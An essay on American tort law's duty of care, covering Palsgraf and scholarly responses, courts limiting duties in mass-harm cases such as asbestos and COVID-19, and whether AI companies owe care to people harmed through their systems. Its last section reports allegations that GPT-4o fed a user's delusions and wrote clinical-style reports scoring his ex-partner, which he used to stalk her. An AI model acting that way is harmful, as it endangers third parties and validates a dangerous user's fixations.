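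Lewinsohn has worked out what this defense implies, in a version he calls Danger Zone. An actor has to ask whether an act creates an unreasonable risk of harming whoever has a certain feature, such as being in a particular place or drinking from a particular water source. If it does, the actor owes a duty to everyone who in fact has that feature, and to nobody else.

The feature can't be "getting hurt by this act," because Palsgraf would then qualify automatically. It must also be what exposes people to the danger. If an act endangers whoever is on a basketball court at noon, and members of a certain club are usually there then, being on the court counts but belonging to the club does not. Cardozo did not say how judges should describe the plaintiff, and these restrictions partly fill that gap.

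The rule requires the actor to foresee the dangerous place, but not who will be in it. Lewinsohn illustrates it with an act that will endanger anyone inside a certain building at noon tomorrow. The actor has excellent reason to believe that Hector will be in the building and Bertha will be across town, but the reverse turns out to be true. If the act injures Bertha, the actor cannot defend himself by saying that he couldn't have known she would be there. If it somehow injures Hector across town, the fact that everyone expected him to be in the building is not enough for him to recover.

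### Is the description a trick?

Ramakrishnan finds it artificial to call Bessie foreseeable because she fits the words "an owner of that building." He compares her with Baldwin, who in his example secretly owns part of an empty house that seems to belong only to Abelard. A developer wants to do some blasting that will probably destroy the house. Ramakrishnan says she may go ahead if she is reasonably certain that Abelard has consented. He thinks Baldwin's share has no bearing on whether she was justified, because Baldwin is not a foreseeable victim in any natural sense, and he concludes that Bessie isn't one either.

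This comparison is a weaker objection than he suggests. The developer has good reason to think that every owner of the house has consented, so her blasting creates no unreasonable risk to its owners, whoever they are. The builder's carelessness did create such a risk, and nobody had consented to it. A generic rule therefore gives the answers Ramakrishnan himself wants about both Bessie and Baldwin. The description is not especially artificial either, since it is how we ordinarily explain why a driver owes care to a cyclist he has never heard of.

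Ramakrishnan has a better case, in which the defendant can foresee the victim but has good reason to think she has agreed to the risk. A factory owner releases toxic chemicals that might kill nearby residents and damage a neighboring plot called Blackacre. His profits do not justify these risks, so he is negligent. He also has excellent evidence that the owner of Blackacre, whoever that is, holds a large stake in the factory and has gladly accepted the pollution because it will make her richer on balance. In fact, the owner has no stake in the factory and never agreed to the pollution.

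When the chemicals ruin her land, it seems obvious that the factory owner must pay. Yet he was careless towards the residents, not towards her under any description. Describing her as "the owner of Blackacre" does not help Cardozo's defenders, because he had good reason to think that the owner of Blackacre had consented.

Readers may side with the owner partly because this case is about land, and Ramakrishnan himself says that property law protects owners even against people who are not at fault. But the case is still convincing with a person in place of the land. Suppose a theater director sets off fireworks much too close to the audience and to a stagehand. The director has a signed form in which the stagehand seems to accept the risk, but another man of the same name signed it. If a rocket burns the stagehand, most people would probably want the director to pay, although he had good reason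 to think that the stagehand had agreed. His carelessness towards the audience seems to make the difference. If the audience had been at a safe distance, the director would not have been careless, and the stagehand's claim would be much weaker.

### The bullet that hits someone else

Lawyers have long accepted liability to an unforeseeable victim in one kind of case. Prosser described a man who shoots at one person and misses. The bullet passes through some bushes and hits a second person, whom the gunman did not know about and had no reason to expect. Courts let the second person sue for battery, an intentional tort, by pretending that the gunman intended to hit him. This doctrine is called transferred intent, and the second and third Restatements both endorse it.

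Cardozo's defenders have to explain why the gunman is liable, and Ramakrishnan argues that they must give up one of their premises to do so. If the gunman breached a duty to the person behind the bushes, then people can owe duties to victims they could not have foreseen. If he breached no such duty but must still pay, then liability does not require a breach of duty to the victim.

Cardozo's remark about the special dangers of shooting suggests that the court may not need to transfer anything, because the gunman may have been careless towards hidden bystanders. This covers most real shootings. To rule out carelessness, Ramakrishnan imagines a murderer who searches the ground to make sure that nobody else is there. By an extraordinary coincidence, someone else has buried a woman alive there, and the police are on their way to dig her out. The murderer misses his target, and the bullet goes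 into the ground and kills her. Nobody could sensibly call him negligent towards her, but her estate should still be able to sue him.

Ramakrishnan also rewrites Palsgraf's own accident. A bigoted guard jostles a boarding passenger to murder her, because he wrongly thinks that she is an actor named Sonia and that Sonia is Indian. This causes an explosion that injures three other people farther down the station. Elise is French, Amna is Indian, and the third is the real Sonia, who is Italian. If each of them must show that the guard intended to harm her, Elise gets nothing, and the court has to choose between Amna and Sonia by deciding whether he was trying to kill an Indian or Sonia. Ramakrishnan rightly calls this exercise ludicrous.

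A defender could say that the gunman owes everyone a duty not to injure them while trying to injure someone else. But if he can owe that duty to a woman hidden underground, Ripstein's point about guiding conduct and Zipursky's about affront no longer explain why the guards could not owe a duty to Palsgraf. Two of Cardozo's followers, Robert Stevens and Allan Beever, instead reject transferred intent. Their position is consistent, but it means the woman's estate would lose because her killer was aiming at somebody else.

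Transferred intent is Ramakrishnan's strongest evidence because courts already enforce it. But he admits that a case with a truly unforeseeable victim is unlikely ever to reach a court. The rulings mostly fit Cardozo's explanation as well as they fit Ramakrishnan's, so his argument depends on what people would think fair in cases that never come up.

### Responsibility without mistreatment

Ramakrishnan proposes that a person who culpably and foreseeably risks infringing someone's right against injury must compensate whoever's right he actually infringes. The more culpable he was, the less foreseeable the damage has to be.

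Under this principle, Bessie can recover damages because the builder carelessly risked destroying a building she partly owned. The owner of Blackacre can recover too. The man who shoots at one person and hits another is so culpable that he must pay even for damage nobody would have expected. But the guards were at worst slightly careless, and the explosion was very hard to foresee, so Palsgraf still loses.

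Requiring plaintiffs to have a right keeps liability from spreading to everyone who loses out. If someone carelessly kills a rare wild animal just before a zoo owner can capture it, the zoo owner loses the profits from exhibiting it, but she cannot sue because she had no right to the animal. If someone carelessly destroys a painting that its owner was about to sell to a dealer for $5,000, and the dealer would have resold it for $10,000, each of them loses $5,000, but only the owner can recover.

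There is good evidence that culpability affects how far liability extends. Roman courts awarded damages more readily for malicious harm than for negligent harm, and according to a leading British judgment of 2002, the more culpable the defendant is, the wider the loss for which he can fairly be responsible. The principle's weakness is that Ramakrishnan does not say how much extra culpability makes up for a given lack of foreseeability, so it is hard to think of a ruling he could not explain by adjusting one or the other.

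He also has to explain why American and English judges keep saying that negligence requires a duty to the victim. He answers that they inherited this language. German law, too, once had separate legal actions, mostly named after particular ways of wronging someone, until its civil code replaced them with general rules, and he doubts that the underlying moral ideas changed much. This history is plausible, but Ripstein would object to the method, because he takes the reasons courts give at face value and thinks the only fair way to test them is to see how judges reason with them. None of Cardozo's four leading defenders appears to have published a reply to Ramakrishnan's article yet.

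### What the generic description gives away

Weinrib and Oberdiek use the generic description to defend Cardozo. Lewinsohn agrees that it correctly states Cardozo's rule but argues that it undermines Cardozo's reason for the rule.

Suppose a man carelessly endangers a building in order to help Bertha, to whom he is devoted, and he has every reason to think she is across town. He may have taken everyone else's interests too lightly for her sake, but he has not taken hers too lightly. Yet if she is in the building and gets hurt, she has a claim against him, and it is no defense that he didn't know she was there. The law therefore compensates people whom the careless person has not slighted, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a tort is an affront to its victim.

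Lewinsohn thinks that people's interests cannot explain the rule either. He describes an unforeseeably powerful explosion in a field that injures both Mutz, who is standing there, and Lutz, who is across town, where everyone had good reason to think people would be safe. Beforehand, the two men were equally unlikely to be in the field. Under Danger Zone, only Mutz has a claim. But people have an interest in not being blown up, and no separate interest in not being blown up inside a foreseeable danger area. If rights exist to protect interests, the natural right to recognize is a right not to be injured by anyone's carelessness, which Palsgraf would have had.

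Weinrib and Ripstein may escape this argument, since they base rights on freedom from other people's control and not on interests. They could say that Bertha was exposed to the very danger that made the act careless, whereas Palsgraf was exposed to a different one. This reply, probably their best, is very close to Goodhart's reason for rejecting Palsgraf's claim, which was about the kind of accident and required no theory about whom the guards had wronged.

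Lewinsohn concludes that nothing deeper than social and legal practice settles who counts as a victim. He compares the question with punishment. The theft alone does not determine how long a thief should spend in prison, so a society has to choose a policy that serves a useful purpose and is fair to those who live under it. He thinks Cardozo's rule is reasonable for a legal system to have, but his explanation of why the system has it sounds more like Andrews.

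### The paraglider

Slavny thinks there is more to it than practice. He imagines that Ali sets off an explosion in a quarry without putting up a fence. Cat is paragliding miles away when an unforeseeable storm blows Cat into the quarry, where the explosion causes serious injuries. If nobody ever goes near the quarry, Ali has done nothing wrong. But if hikers often pass through it, he has been careless towards them, and Slavny thinks he has also wronged Cat, even if every hiker escapes injury.

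Slavny's evidence is how Ali ought to feel. Ali's friends can comfort him by saying that it wasn't his fault if the quarry was always deserted, but not if he ignored the hikers' safety. Slavny adds that if Ali had also injured someone in an innocent accident, and could apologize to only one of the two, he should apologize to Cat. This is persuasive, though apologizing is a much smaller burden than paying damages. Slavny accepts that Ali might owe Cat the apology without owing her compensation, for example if there were so many victims that paying them all would ruin him.

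Danger Zone gives the same answers, because Cat ended up in a place where Ali should have expected people to be. But Ali's relation to Cat is the same whether or not hikers use the quarry, so Cat's claim depends on how Ali treated somebody else. Cardozo thought this kind of dependence absurd. He objected that a passenger's protection could not depend on whether the thing a guard tripped over belonged to a stranger. A defender who uses generic descriptions to help Bertha and Bessie has to accept that Cat's claim can depend on Ali's treatment of others, and so can no longer use the best argument in Cardozo's opinion.

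The defender can point out that Ali's act was careless because of the danger of an explosion in the quarry, whereas someone who trips over a suitcase doesn't expect an explosion. Slavny builds this difference into the narrower of the two principles he considers, under which a careless act wrongs an unforeseeable victim only if what happens to the victim is similar enough to what made the act careless. By this test, which resembles the third Restatement's limit on liability, the guards did not wrong Palsgraf.

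Slavny admits that "similar enough" is hard to define. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a 1963 British case, Post Office workers had left a lamp near an open hole. A boy tripped over the lamp, which fell into the hole and exploded. He fell in too and was badly burned. The House of Lords ruled for him because burns were foreseeable, even if the explosion was not.

Under Slavny's broader principle, which drops the similarity test, people wrong anyone they harm through a wrongful act, as long as the chain of causes is not too strange. Palsgraf might have a stronger claim under that principle, depending on how strange it was that the parcel contained fireworks. Even so, Slavny thinks the court was right about the tort of negligence. He would say that if the guards wronged her, it was a different kind of wrong, which the court may have had good reason not to remedy.

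### Wronged without a right

According to Lewinsohn, the legal philosopher Nicolas Cornell thinks Cardozo was right that the guards did not violate Palsgraf's rights, but wrong to conclude that she had no grievance. In Cornell's view, rights set limits in advance on what people may do. A person who suffers through someone else's wrongdoing can have a claim to an apology or compensation afterwards, even if the act violated none of her rights.

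Slavny describes an example from Cornell in which someone has negligently failed to warn two children about a fireworks display and now has time to warn only one. Only one child has a family who would grieve. Cornell says that the family's grief should not affect the choice, which suggests that the family has no right in the matter. But if their child dies, the negligent person has surely wronged the parents too.

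The example is less clear than it seems, because many people would hesitate to favor a child for having a family, whatever they think about rights. Slavny instead imagines a runaway trolley that will kill one of two people. Nobody would see the first die, but five bystanders would see the second die and suffer severe trauma for the rest of their lives. All else being equal, it seems right to save the second person for the bystanders' sake, and this is even harder to deny with a thousand bystanders. If so, harm to third parties does affect what people may do beforehand, and Cornell has not shown that someone can be wronged without having their rights violated.

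Cornell's view fits the family claims that Andrews relied on, since few people would deny that children who lose their father to someone's carelessness have a complaint of their own. Ramakrishnan objects, however, that the view would also compensate people like the zoo owner, who lost only a chance of profit, and that it contains nothing like proximate cause to limit total liability. He finds it more plausible as an account of when apologies are owed. That seems right, and it would mean that the railroad owed Palsgraf an apology but no damages.

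### Does it matter who wronged whom?

Many American law professors think this debate is about the wrong question. In their economic view, liability rules should discourage behavior that does more harm than good and place the cost of accidents on those who can best bear it. A court should therefore ask whether making railroads pay for injuries like Palsgraf's would lead them to behave better, and at what cost, rather than whether the guards wronged her.

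Making the railroad pay Palsgraf would add legal costs and probably not make the platform noticeably safer. Suppose pushing a passenger onto a moving train has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $12,000 injury to him or someone beside him, an average of $12 a push, and making him wait for the next train costs $10. A railroad that must pay for those injuries already has a reason to forbid pushing. The chance that a parcel contains explosives might add a fraction of a cent to that average, and a company that doesn't know about the danger cannot respond to it.

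The economic view also gives a simple reason to describe potential victims generically. Someone deciding how careful to be near a crowded building needs to know roughly how many people he might hurt and how badly. Their names make no difference, so there is no reason to excuse him because Bertha was inside instead of Hector.

Ripstein objects that economists cannot explain why damages should go to the victim, or why the amount should match her injury. A fine paid to the state could discourage carelessness just as well. An economist can answer that victims know what happened to them and have a strong motive to sue, which makes them useful enforcers. Ripstein would object that this treats the victim's complaint as a means to some other goal. People generally think that the injurer owes the victim money because he wronged her, and would think so even if an inspector could have caught him more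 cheaply.

The two approaches are not always far apart. Hylton, who argues from economics, says that he and Zipursky both belong to a small group of scholars who pay close attention to legal doctrine. *Policy and Relationality in Tort Law* (2025) takes the middle position that tort law has to adapt to questions of public policy, but only to a limited extent, because its moral authority comes from treating each case as a matter between two people.

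### What each side has to give up

Cardozo's defenders would like to hold three things at once:

1. A victim can recover only if the careless person breached a duty to her.
2. He breaches a duty to her only if he mistreats her, judged by what he had reason to believe.
3. Bertha, the owner of Blackacre and the person behind the bushes should all recover.

These claims are inconsistent. Stevens and Beever give up part of the last one when they reject transferred intent, but hardly anyone would deny Bertha compensation. Defenders who rely on generic descriptions can still say that the law requires a duty to the victim, but they have to weaken the claim about mistreatment, because they can no longer infer from that duty that anyone treated her badly. Andrews gives up the same claim more openly.

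Ramakrishnan drops the requirement that the defendant owed the victim a duty. He can then agree with Cardozo about what mistreatment is and still allow compensation for all three victims, but this commits him to saying that judges have misdescribed their own law for a century. Economists also drop that requirement, and with it the idea that a court is settling a complaint between two people.

The claim about mistreatment is the easiest to give up, because it is the one that ordinary cases like Bertha's contradict, and dropping it does not require a court to award Palsgraf damages. But some results would depend on what replaces it. One example is the man who speeds across his own land with a friend in the car and hits an unexpected camper. The camper loses under Lewinsohn's Danger Zone, as he does under Cardozo's rule. Under Slavny's principle, the driver has wronged the camper, because the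 risk of a crash is exactly what made the driving careless. Ramakrishnan's principle also seems to favor the camper, since the driver carelessly risked injuring somebody and then injured the camper.

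## How do courts limit duties when almost anyone is foreseeable?

Helen Palsgraf lost because a dropped parcel seemed to threaten only the people beside it. Foreseeability limits liability much less when a danger is obvious and threatens many people. A power company knows that a blackout could hurt almost anyone in the city, and an employer in a pandemic knows that a worker who catches the virus will take it home. Judges who want to limit liability in such cases have instead required a prior relationship between the parties, treated some types of loss as less deserving of protection, protected only a small group of the people at risk, or found, on policy grounds, no duty to any of them.

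### Who signed the contract

Cardozo faced this problem less than three years after *Palsgraf*. Fred Stern & Co. had hired the accounting firm Touche to audit its books and certify its balance sheet for the end of 1923. Quimbee's *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche* recounts that Stern's officers gave the auditors false figures and that Touche certified a net worth of $1,070,715.26. Touche knew Stern would show the balance sheet to banks, creditors and others it dealt with. One lender, Ultramares, could not get its money back from Stern and sued Touche instead. Touche said it had never heard of Ultramares. Ultramares replied that it belonged to a group an auditor should expect to rely on the accounts, and a jury awarded it $187,576, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

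In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, Cardozo (1931) rejected a negligence claim against auditors, even though a careful auditor would have seen that a false balance sheet endangered lenders, including ones it had never heard of. His argument, which *Palsgraf* lacked, was that if accountants owed care to everyone who might rely on their work, a "thoughtless slip or blunder" could expose them to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class." EBSCO's *Ultramares Case Establishes Liability for Auditors* quotes his conclusion that liability for an honest blunder is "bounded by the contract." Touche could still be liable for fraud.

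This argument about the amount of liability is closer to Andrews's dissent in *Palsgraf* than to Cardozo's opinion, except that Cardozo used it to limit duty.

Cardozo sometimes imposed a duty without a contract between the parties. In *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), a seller of beans had hired a public weigher to certify the weight of a shipment, and the court held the weigher liable to the buyer. The weigher's mistake could hurt one known buyer, by an amount that depended on the weight of the beans, whereas Stern could show its balance sheet to anyone. The House of Lords later gave a better reason for protecting auditors in *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), where a company had launched a takeover after reading misleading accounts. The law required the audit to help shareholders supervise the company, not to help anyone decide whether to buy more shares. This reason limits the duty to the purpose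 of the work, so it would make sense even if only one investor had lost money. It might not have protected Touche, though, because Touche knew that Stern would use the balance sheet in its financial dealings.

The contract limit is much harder to defend when someone is physically injured. On July 13, 1977, Con Edison's power system failed, blacking out most of New York City for 25 hours. Julius Strauss, 77, lived in a Queens apartment building where an electric pump supplied the water. On the second day, he was on his way to the basement for water when he fell on the dark, defective stairs. A jury in another case had already found Con Edison grossly negligent, partly because an employee had not followed instructions to reduce the load after lightning hit the system. Strauss bought the electricity for his apartment from Con Edison, but his landlord bought the electricity for the stairs.

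In *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co.* (1985), Judge Kaye ruled for a 5–2 majority of New York's highest court that Con Edison owed Strauss no duty for his injury on the stairs. She accepted that the injury might have been foreseeable, but she wanted to protect the company from "crushing exposure to liability." She relied partly on *Moch*, which Cardozo had written earlier in the same year as *Palsgraf*. In *Moch*, a warehouse burned down after a water company failed to keep up the pressure in the city's hydrants, and the owner lost because the company's contract was with the city.

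A dissenting judge in the lower court thought the tenants of one building were a small enough group to protect. Kaye answered that the same could be said of the building's visitors, people making deliveries, a store's customers and an office's occupants. This is a good answer because a blackout can affect every building at once, and these small groups together make an enormous one.

It does not show that the contract was the right limit. The limit is easy to apply, and it left Con Edison liable to its own customers for gross negligence. But it makes an injured person's claim depend on who paid for the electricity. Strauss might have had a claim if he had fallen in his own dark kitchen, and Kaye left open whether a customer's wife would have one if she fell there. In a ruling reported by the New York Appellate Digest (2015), a man who owned shares in the cooperative that owned his building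 could not sue Con Edison, because the cooperative was the customer. A contract is a sensible limit when the two sides could have bargained over the loss, as a lender and an auditor might, but people do not bargain with a power company over falls on dark stairs.

### Money and grief

Ultramares lost only money, and courts have long been more willing to refuse claims for purely financial loss than claims for physical injury. California's supreme court gave some reasons in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), when it refused to let investors sue a company's auditors for negligence. The court said that it is hard to tell how far an audit caused a bad investment, that investors can often protect themselves by contract, and that auditors already have a business interest in being accurate. These reasons would apply even to a small group of investors, but none applies to an old man injured on a dark staircase.

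Claims for grief are harder to dismiss, because nobody can protect themselves from grief by contract. In Quimbee's *Thing v. La Chusa*, James La Chusa's car hit and seriously injured John Thing. John's mother, Maria, was nearby but did not see or hear the accident. She ran to the scene when she learned of it and found her son bloody and unconscious in the road. Any careful driver could foresee that injuring a boy might also cause suffering to his mother, grandparents, friends and teacher.

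In *Thing v. La Chusa* (1989), Justice Eagleson wrote the main opinion rejecting Maria Thing's claim for distress. He thought foresight could not be the only limit on such damages because, in a line that Witt and Savige quote, "there are clear judicial days on which a court can foresee forever." California now lets a bystander recover for distress only if she is closely related to the victim, is at the scene and knows the accident is injuring the victim as it happens, and suffers serious distress as a result. Thing's claim failed because she arrived after the accident.

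The result in *Thing* seems arbitrary, since a mother who happened to look out of a window at the right moment could have recovered. A rule can be arbitrary in where it draws the line, or because it depends on something irrelevant. A voting age of 18 is arbitrary in the first way, since many 17-year-olds would vote sensibly, but age is related to judgment. Allowing only people with driveways to vote would be arbitrary in the second way, which is worse. The rule in *Thing* is mostly arbitrary in the first way, because watching a car hit one's child is a distinct kind of shock, though the rule is harsh to a mother who arrives within a minute. The rule in *Strauss* is closer to the second, because who pays to light a staircase has nothing to do with how dangerous it is in the dark.

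### Protecting only the household

In *Kesner v. Superior Court of Alameda County* (2016), the Supreme Court of California limited the duty of care to people who live with a worker exposed to asbestos. George Kesner worked at a plant that made brake shoes containing asbestos. From 1973 to 1979, his nephew Johnny spent about three nights a week at his home, and sometimes slept near him or roughhoused with him while George was still in his work clothes. The court also heard the case of Lynne Haver, whose former husband had worked around asbestos for a railway. Johnny and Lynne both died of mesothelioma, a cancer closely associated with asbestos.

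The court found the danger foreseeable. By 1965 a medical journal had described fatal cases in people whose only known exposure came from living with an asbestos worker. Federal rules issued in 1972 required employers to provide changing rooms, and separate lockers so that work clothes would not contaminate street clothes.

The companies' best argument was that a duty would have no natural end. They argued that if they owed care to Lynne Haver, they would also owe it to babysitters, neighbors, laundry workers and fellow commuters on the bus. Justice Goodwin Liu, writing for a unanimous court, limited the duty to members of a worker's household, who as a group are the most likely to have genuine claims because they have close contact with the worker for years. Liu admitted that a regular carpool companion might also have breathed in a lot of asbestos, and that any such rule excludes some people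 the defendant harmed.

The exact position of this line is arbitrary, but living with someone is a fair proxy for long exposure. Johnny himself was a borderline case, and the court left the lower courts to consider whether three nights a week made him a member of his uncle's household. Tennessee's supreme court had chosen a looser test in *Satterfield* (2008), one that covers people who regularly spend long periods in close contact with a worker's contaminated clothes. That test follows the danger more closely and might include the carpool companion, but it leaves more room for dispute.

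Many courts would not have gone even this far. Cutting (2017), one of the lawyers for the brake company, wrote in *California's Latest Litigation Invitation* that most courts to face the question had refused to recognize a duty. The Supreme Court of California had already disputed that count, arguing that several of those courts, including New York's, required a prior relationship before they would find any duty and so had never weighed the danger to families as California did. This difference explains the disagreement and shows how much a court's decision depends on the limit it starts with.

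### Refusing everyone

Sometimes a court decides that no group should be owed a duty. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people killed with handguns and a man who had survived a shooting sued handgun manufacturers. They argued that the companies had sold guns so carelessly that many reached criminals through an underground market. Only one of the guns used in the shootings had been found, so the trial judge let the plaintiffs seek damages from each company according to its market share. The jury held three manufacturers liable for part of the survivor's damages.

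New York's highest court then ruled unanimously that the manufacturers had owed the victims no duty. Judge Richard Wesley relied partly on the number of possible claimants, which included anyone shot with an illegally obtained handgun and so ran into the thousands. He also reasoned that the companies had no relationship with the victims and little control over the criminals (separate rules govern duties to control or warn about dangerous people), and that each gun had passed through several hands. Finally, the evidence did not show that more careful marketing would have kept guns away from these particular criminals. That last reason is the most principled, because it would defeat even a single victim's claim. Wesley left room for a future case with better evidence.

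The California Supreme Court declined to impose a duty in a case with fewer such complications. Robert Kuciemba started work on a San Francisco construction site for Victory Woodworks in May 2020. About two months later, according to his complaint, the company brought in workers from another site who might have been exposed to COVID-19, without taking the precautions required by a local health order. Robert caught the virus and gave it to his wife, Corby, who was hospitalized for several weeks and at one point needed a respirator. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks, Inc*, Justice Corrigan (2023) wrote for a unanimous court that employers have no duty to workers' households to prevent the spread of COVID-19, even though the harm was foreseeable. Justice Liu, who had written *Kesner*, joined her opinion.

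### Why asbestos and not COVID-19?

California law starts from a position close to Andrews's. A statute makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, and judges make exceptions only for whole categories of cases. They weigh foreseeability against policy factors such as blame, the prevention of future harm, the burden of a duty and the availability of insurance. In both cases the court thought that foreseeability and blame favored a duty, but the cases differed in other respects.

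| | Asbestos (*Kesner*) | COVID-19 (*Kuciemba*) |
|---|---|---|
| Possible defendants | Companies that used asbestos | Every employer in California |
| Possible claimants | Household members who developed a rare cancer | Millions of household members |
| Contact needed | Close and repeated | As little as 15 minutes |
| Precautions | Showers, lockers and on-site laundry | Masks, distancing and quarantine, which depend partly on the workers and cannot remove the risk |
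| Feared cost to the public | More lawsuits, but no loss of a valuable service | More lawsuits, and essential services slowed or closed |

Corrigan considered the number of people the most important difference. She borrowed a federal judge's remark that the possible COVID-19 claimants were "an ocean" rather than a pool. Lawsuits would also be hard to dismiss early, because each would depend on where one worker had been and what precautions he had taken.

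Some of this is hard to reconcile with *Kesner*. The asbestos companies in that case also argued that their claimants might have been exposed elsewhere, and the court replied that other sources of exposure had no bearing on duty. In *Kuciemba*, the court treated other sources as a reason to give less weight to the link between the employer's conduct and the injury. The *Kesner* court also said that the most important burden is the cost of being careful, and that sparing careless companies the full cost of past wrongs was not a proper reason to deny a duty. Corrigan answered that the test has always mentioned the burden of a duty "with resulting liability for breach." She is right about the wording, but the court's emphasis had plainly changed.

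The burden of taking care distinguishes the cases less clearly than the table suggests. Employers already had to protect their workers from the virus, and most precautions that protect Robert at work also protect Corby at home. Corrigan replied that fear of lawsuits could push employers beyond reasonable care, causing them to slow down essential work or close. This is her best argument, but it is a prediction, and she called the risk of future closures "hypothetical."

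Her argument against limiting the duty to households is weaker. She thought that limit would be more arbitrary for COVID-19 because the virus spreads so easily that a larger share of the injured would fall outside it. But a rule that no one is owed a duty excludes all of them. The court may have doubted that it could keep the duty limited to households once a visitor who had caught the virus in 15 minutes asked for the same protection. That worry is reasonable, but it concerns later claims rather than Corby's.

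The two decisions can be reconciled as judgments of degree. Employers could largely contain asbestos, which threatened a limited number of families, but not the virus, which threatened nearly everyone. But neither opinion provides a test for telling beforehand when there are too many potential plaintiffs to impose a duty. A different theory of duty would not have helped Corby much either. A federal court applying the law of Wisconsin, where everyone owes a duty to the world, rejected a similar claim because it saw no sensible stopping point for liability.

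### Does the worst carelessness go unanswered?

Judge Bernard Meyer, dissenting in *Strauss*, called it "perverse" that the more people a grossly negligent company injures, the less responsibility it bears. The objection is stronger because courts deciding whether someone was careless normally require more care when a danger threatens thousands of people than when it threatens one. A no-duty rule can therefore remove liability because many people were at risk, even though that same fact called for more care.

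Suppose a power company could spend $1 million to prevent a failure that has a one in 100 chance of happening and would injure 10,000 people at an average cost of $20,000 each. The expected harm is $2 million, so the company should spend the money. If only a fifth of the injured can sue, its expected liability is $400,000, and it saves money by doing nothing. Regulators and angry customers may still make it act, but liability alone no longer gives it enough reason to prevent the failure.

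Courts reply that full liability could destroy the company. The victims might then collect only part of what it owed them, and everyone else would lose the service. Kaye thought the effects of a citywide blackout were obvious enough not to need proof at a hearing. Meyer wanted Con Edison to show a judge how seriously liability threatened it. He pointed out that the company could ask its regulator for higher rates, or a lower return for shareholders, to cover the judgments. Denying claims leaves the losses with the injured, or with the taxpayers who support them once their savings are gone.

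Meyer's argument was stronger. The threat of ruin is a serious reason to limit liability, but a company that relies on it should have to provide some figures, and the court did not require any from Con Edison. Courts also treat large numbers of potential plaintiffs inconsistently. Car makers owe care to millions of drivers and bystanders, and the Supreme Court of California compared household asbestos claims with claims over chemicals released into the air or groundwater, where the number of victims can be just as uncertain. In such cases judges usually let the claims go ahead and leave the company to insure itself or raise its prices.

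Limiting duties is hard partly because judges can shrink the group of people who may sue but cannot easily award everyone in a large group a tenth of their losses. A legislature can cap damages, set up a compensation fund or pay victims from taxes. It can also shield defendants from liability, as Wisconsin's did for COVID-19 claims. California's legislature considered a bill to shield businesses from such claims but did not pass it, and Corrigan declined to infer anything from that. Robert Kuciemba could still claim workers' compensation for his own illness, but Corby could not claim it for hers because she was not an employee.

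## Do AI companies owe a duty to strangers harmed through their systems?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, faces lawsuits over people whom its users threatened or killed. Some claims allege that the chatbot made a user more dangerous by feeding his delusions or helping him plan. Others allege that OpenAI saw the danger and did not cut the user off or warn anyone.

The difference matters because people whose own conduct creates a risk of physical injury ordinarily owe care to those it foreseeably endangers, but American law does not generally require anyone to protect strangers from someone else's crime. For example, a man who overhears a murder plot on a bus has no legal duty to call the police. Claimants who fault OpenAI for staying silent therefore need an exception to this rule, and the best-known one comes from California.

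### A therapist, a released teenager and a buried cable

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at a University of California hospital that he was going to kill a woman when she came home from a summer abroad. He didn't name her, but she was easily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained him at the psychologist's request, then released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

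In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect someone if they realize, or by professional standards should realize, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to that person. Reasonable care can include warning the victim or calling the police. The duty came from the therapist's relationship with his patient, Poddar, since the therapist had no relationship with Tarasoff, the woman Poddar killed. So it does not matter much that OpenAI never dealt with the victims. The harder question is whether OpenAI's relationship with a user is enough like a therapist's relationship with a patient.

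The same court set a limit in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). The county had released a teenage offender to his mother, although he had said he would kill a young child in the neighborhood. Within a day he killed a five-year-old boy. The court ruled that the county had no duty to warn anyone, because the threat was not aimed at a particular child and general warnings would do little good. Justice Mathew Tobriner, who had written *Tarasoff*, dissented, arguing that the county could at least have warned the mother.

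*Thompson* requires more than *Palsgraf* does. "A young child in the neighborhood" describes a fairly small group, and the boy belonged to it, so Cardozo would readily have called him foreseeable. The California court required a victim whom the county could have identified beforehand before it would impose a duty to warn. A later California statute likewise limits therapists' liability to serious threats against a "reasonably identifiable" victim.

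Florida's leading case is more favorable to plaintiffs, but it concerns a defendant's own conduct. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), a power company had marked where it was safe to dig, and Thomas McCain was injured when his trenching machine hit a buried cable. The Florida Supreme Court held that a duty exists whenever someone's conduct creates a "foreseeable zone of risk," so the company did not need to know who would be digging. How the particular injury came about is a matter of proximate cause.

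### The woman who says she warned the company

An anonymous plaintiff, Jane Doe, says her ex-boyfriend used ChatGPT to stalk her. Her complaint, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (filed by Edelson PC on April 9, 2026), alleges that GPT-4o, the model he used, encouraged him to think he had found a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. The model also allegedly wrote dozens of reports on Doe in clinical language, one of which scored his integrity at 96 percent and hers at 26. She says he sent such reports to her family, friends and colleagues.

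The allegations about what OpenAI knew are unusually specific. On August 28, 2025, the company deactivated the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and rejected his appeal. The next day it restored the account and apologized. He then emailed its safety team a link to a report that gave Doe's full name. On November 13 Doe wrote to the company, named him as her stalker and asked for a permanent ban. An employee replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling," but Doe says she heard nothing more. Death threats followed, and police arrested him in January 2026.

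One of Doe's allegations is weakly supported. Her lawyers say that when an employee reviewed the man's account in August, it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion." But their evidence is a screenshot he sent her around September 25, and elsewhere they use the same title to show that he got worse after OpenAI restored his access. Doe had not seen the chat logs when she sued, so she could not say what the account contained when the employee reviewed it.

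Doe was at least as easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff, but even if *Tarasoff* applies to OpenAI, a warning would have told her little she did not already know. She wanted OpenAI to stop giving him access, so her first claim is for negligent entrustment, which people usually bring against someone who lent a car or a gun to a person they knew was dangerous. Negligent entrustment fits better than a duty to warn because OpenAI took an active step when it restored the account.

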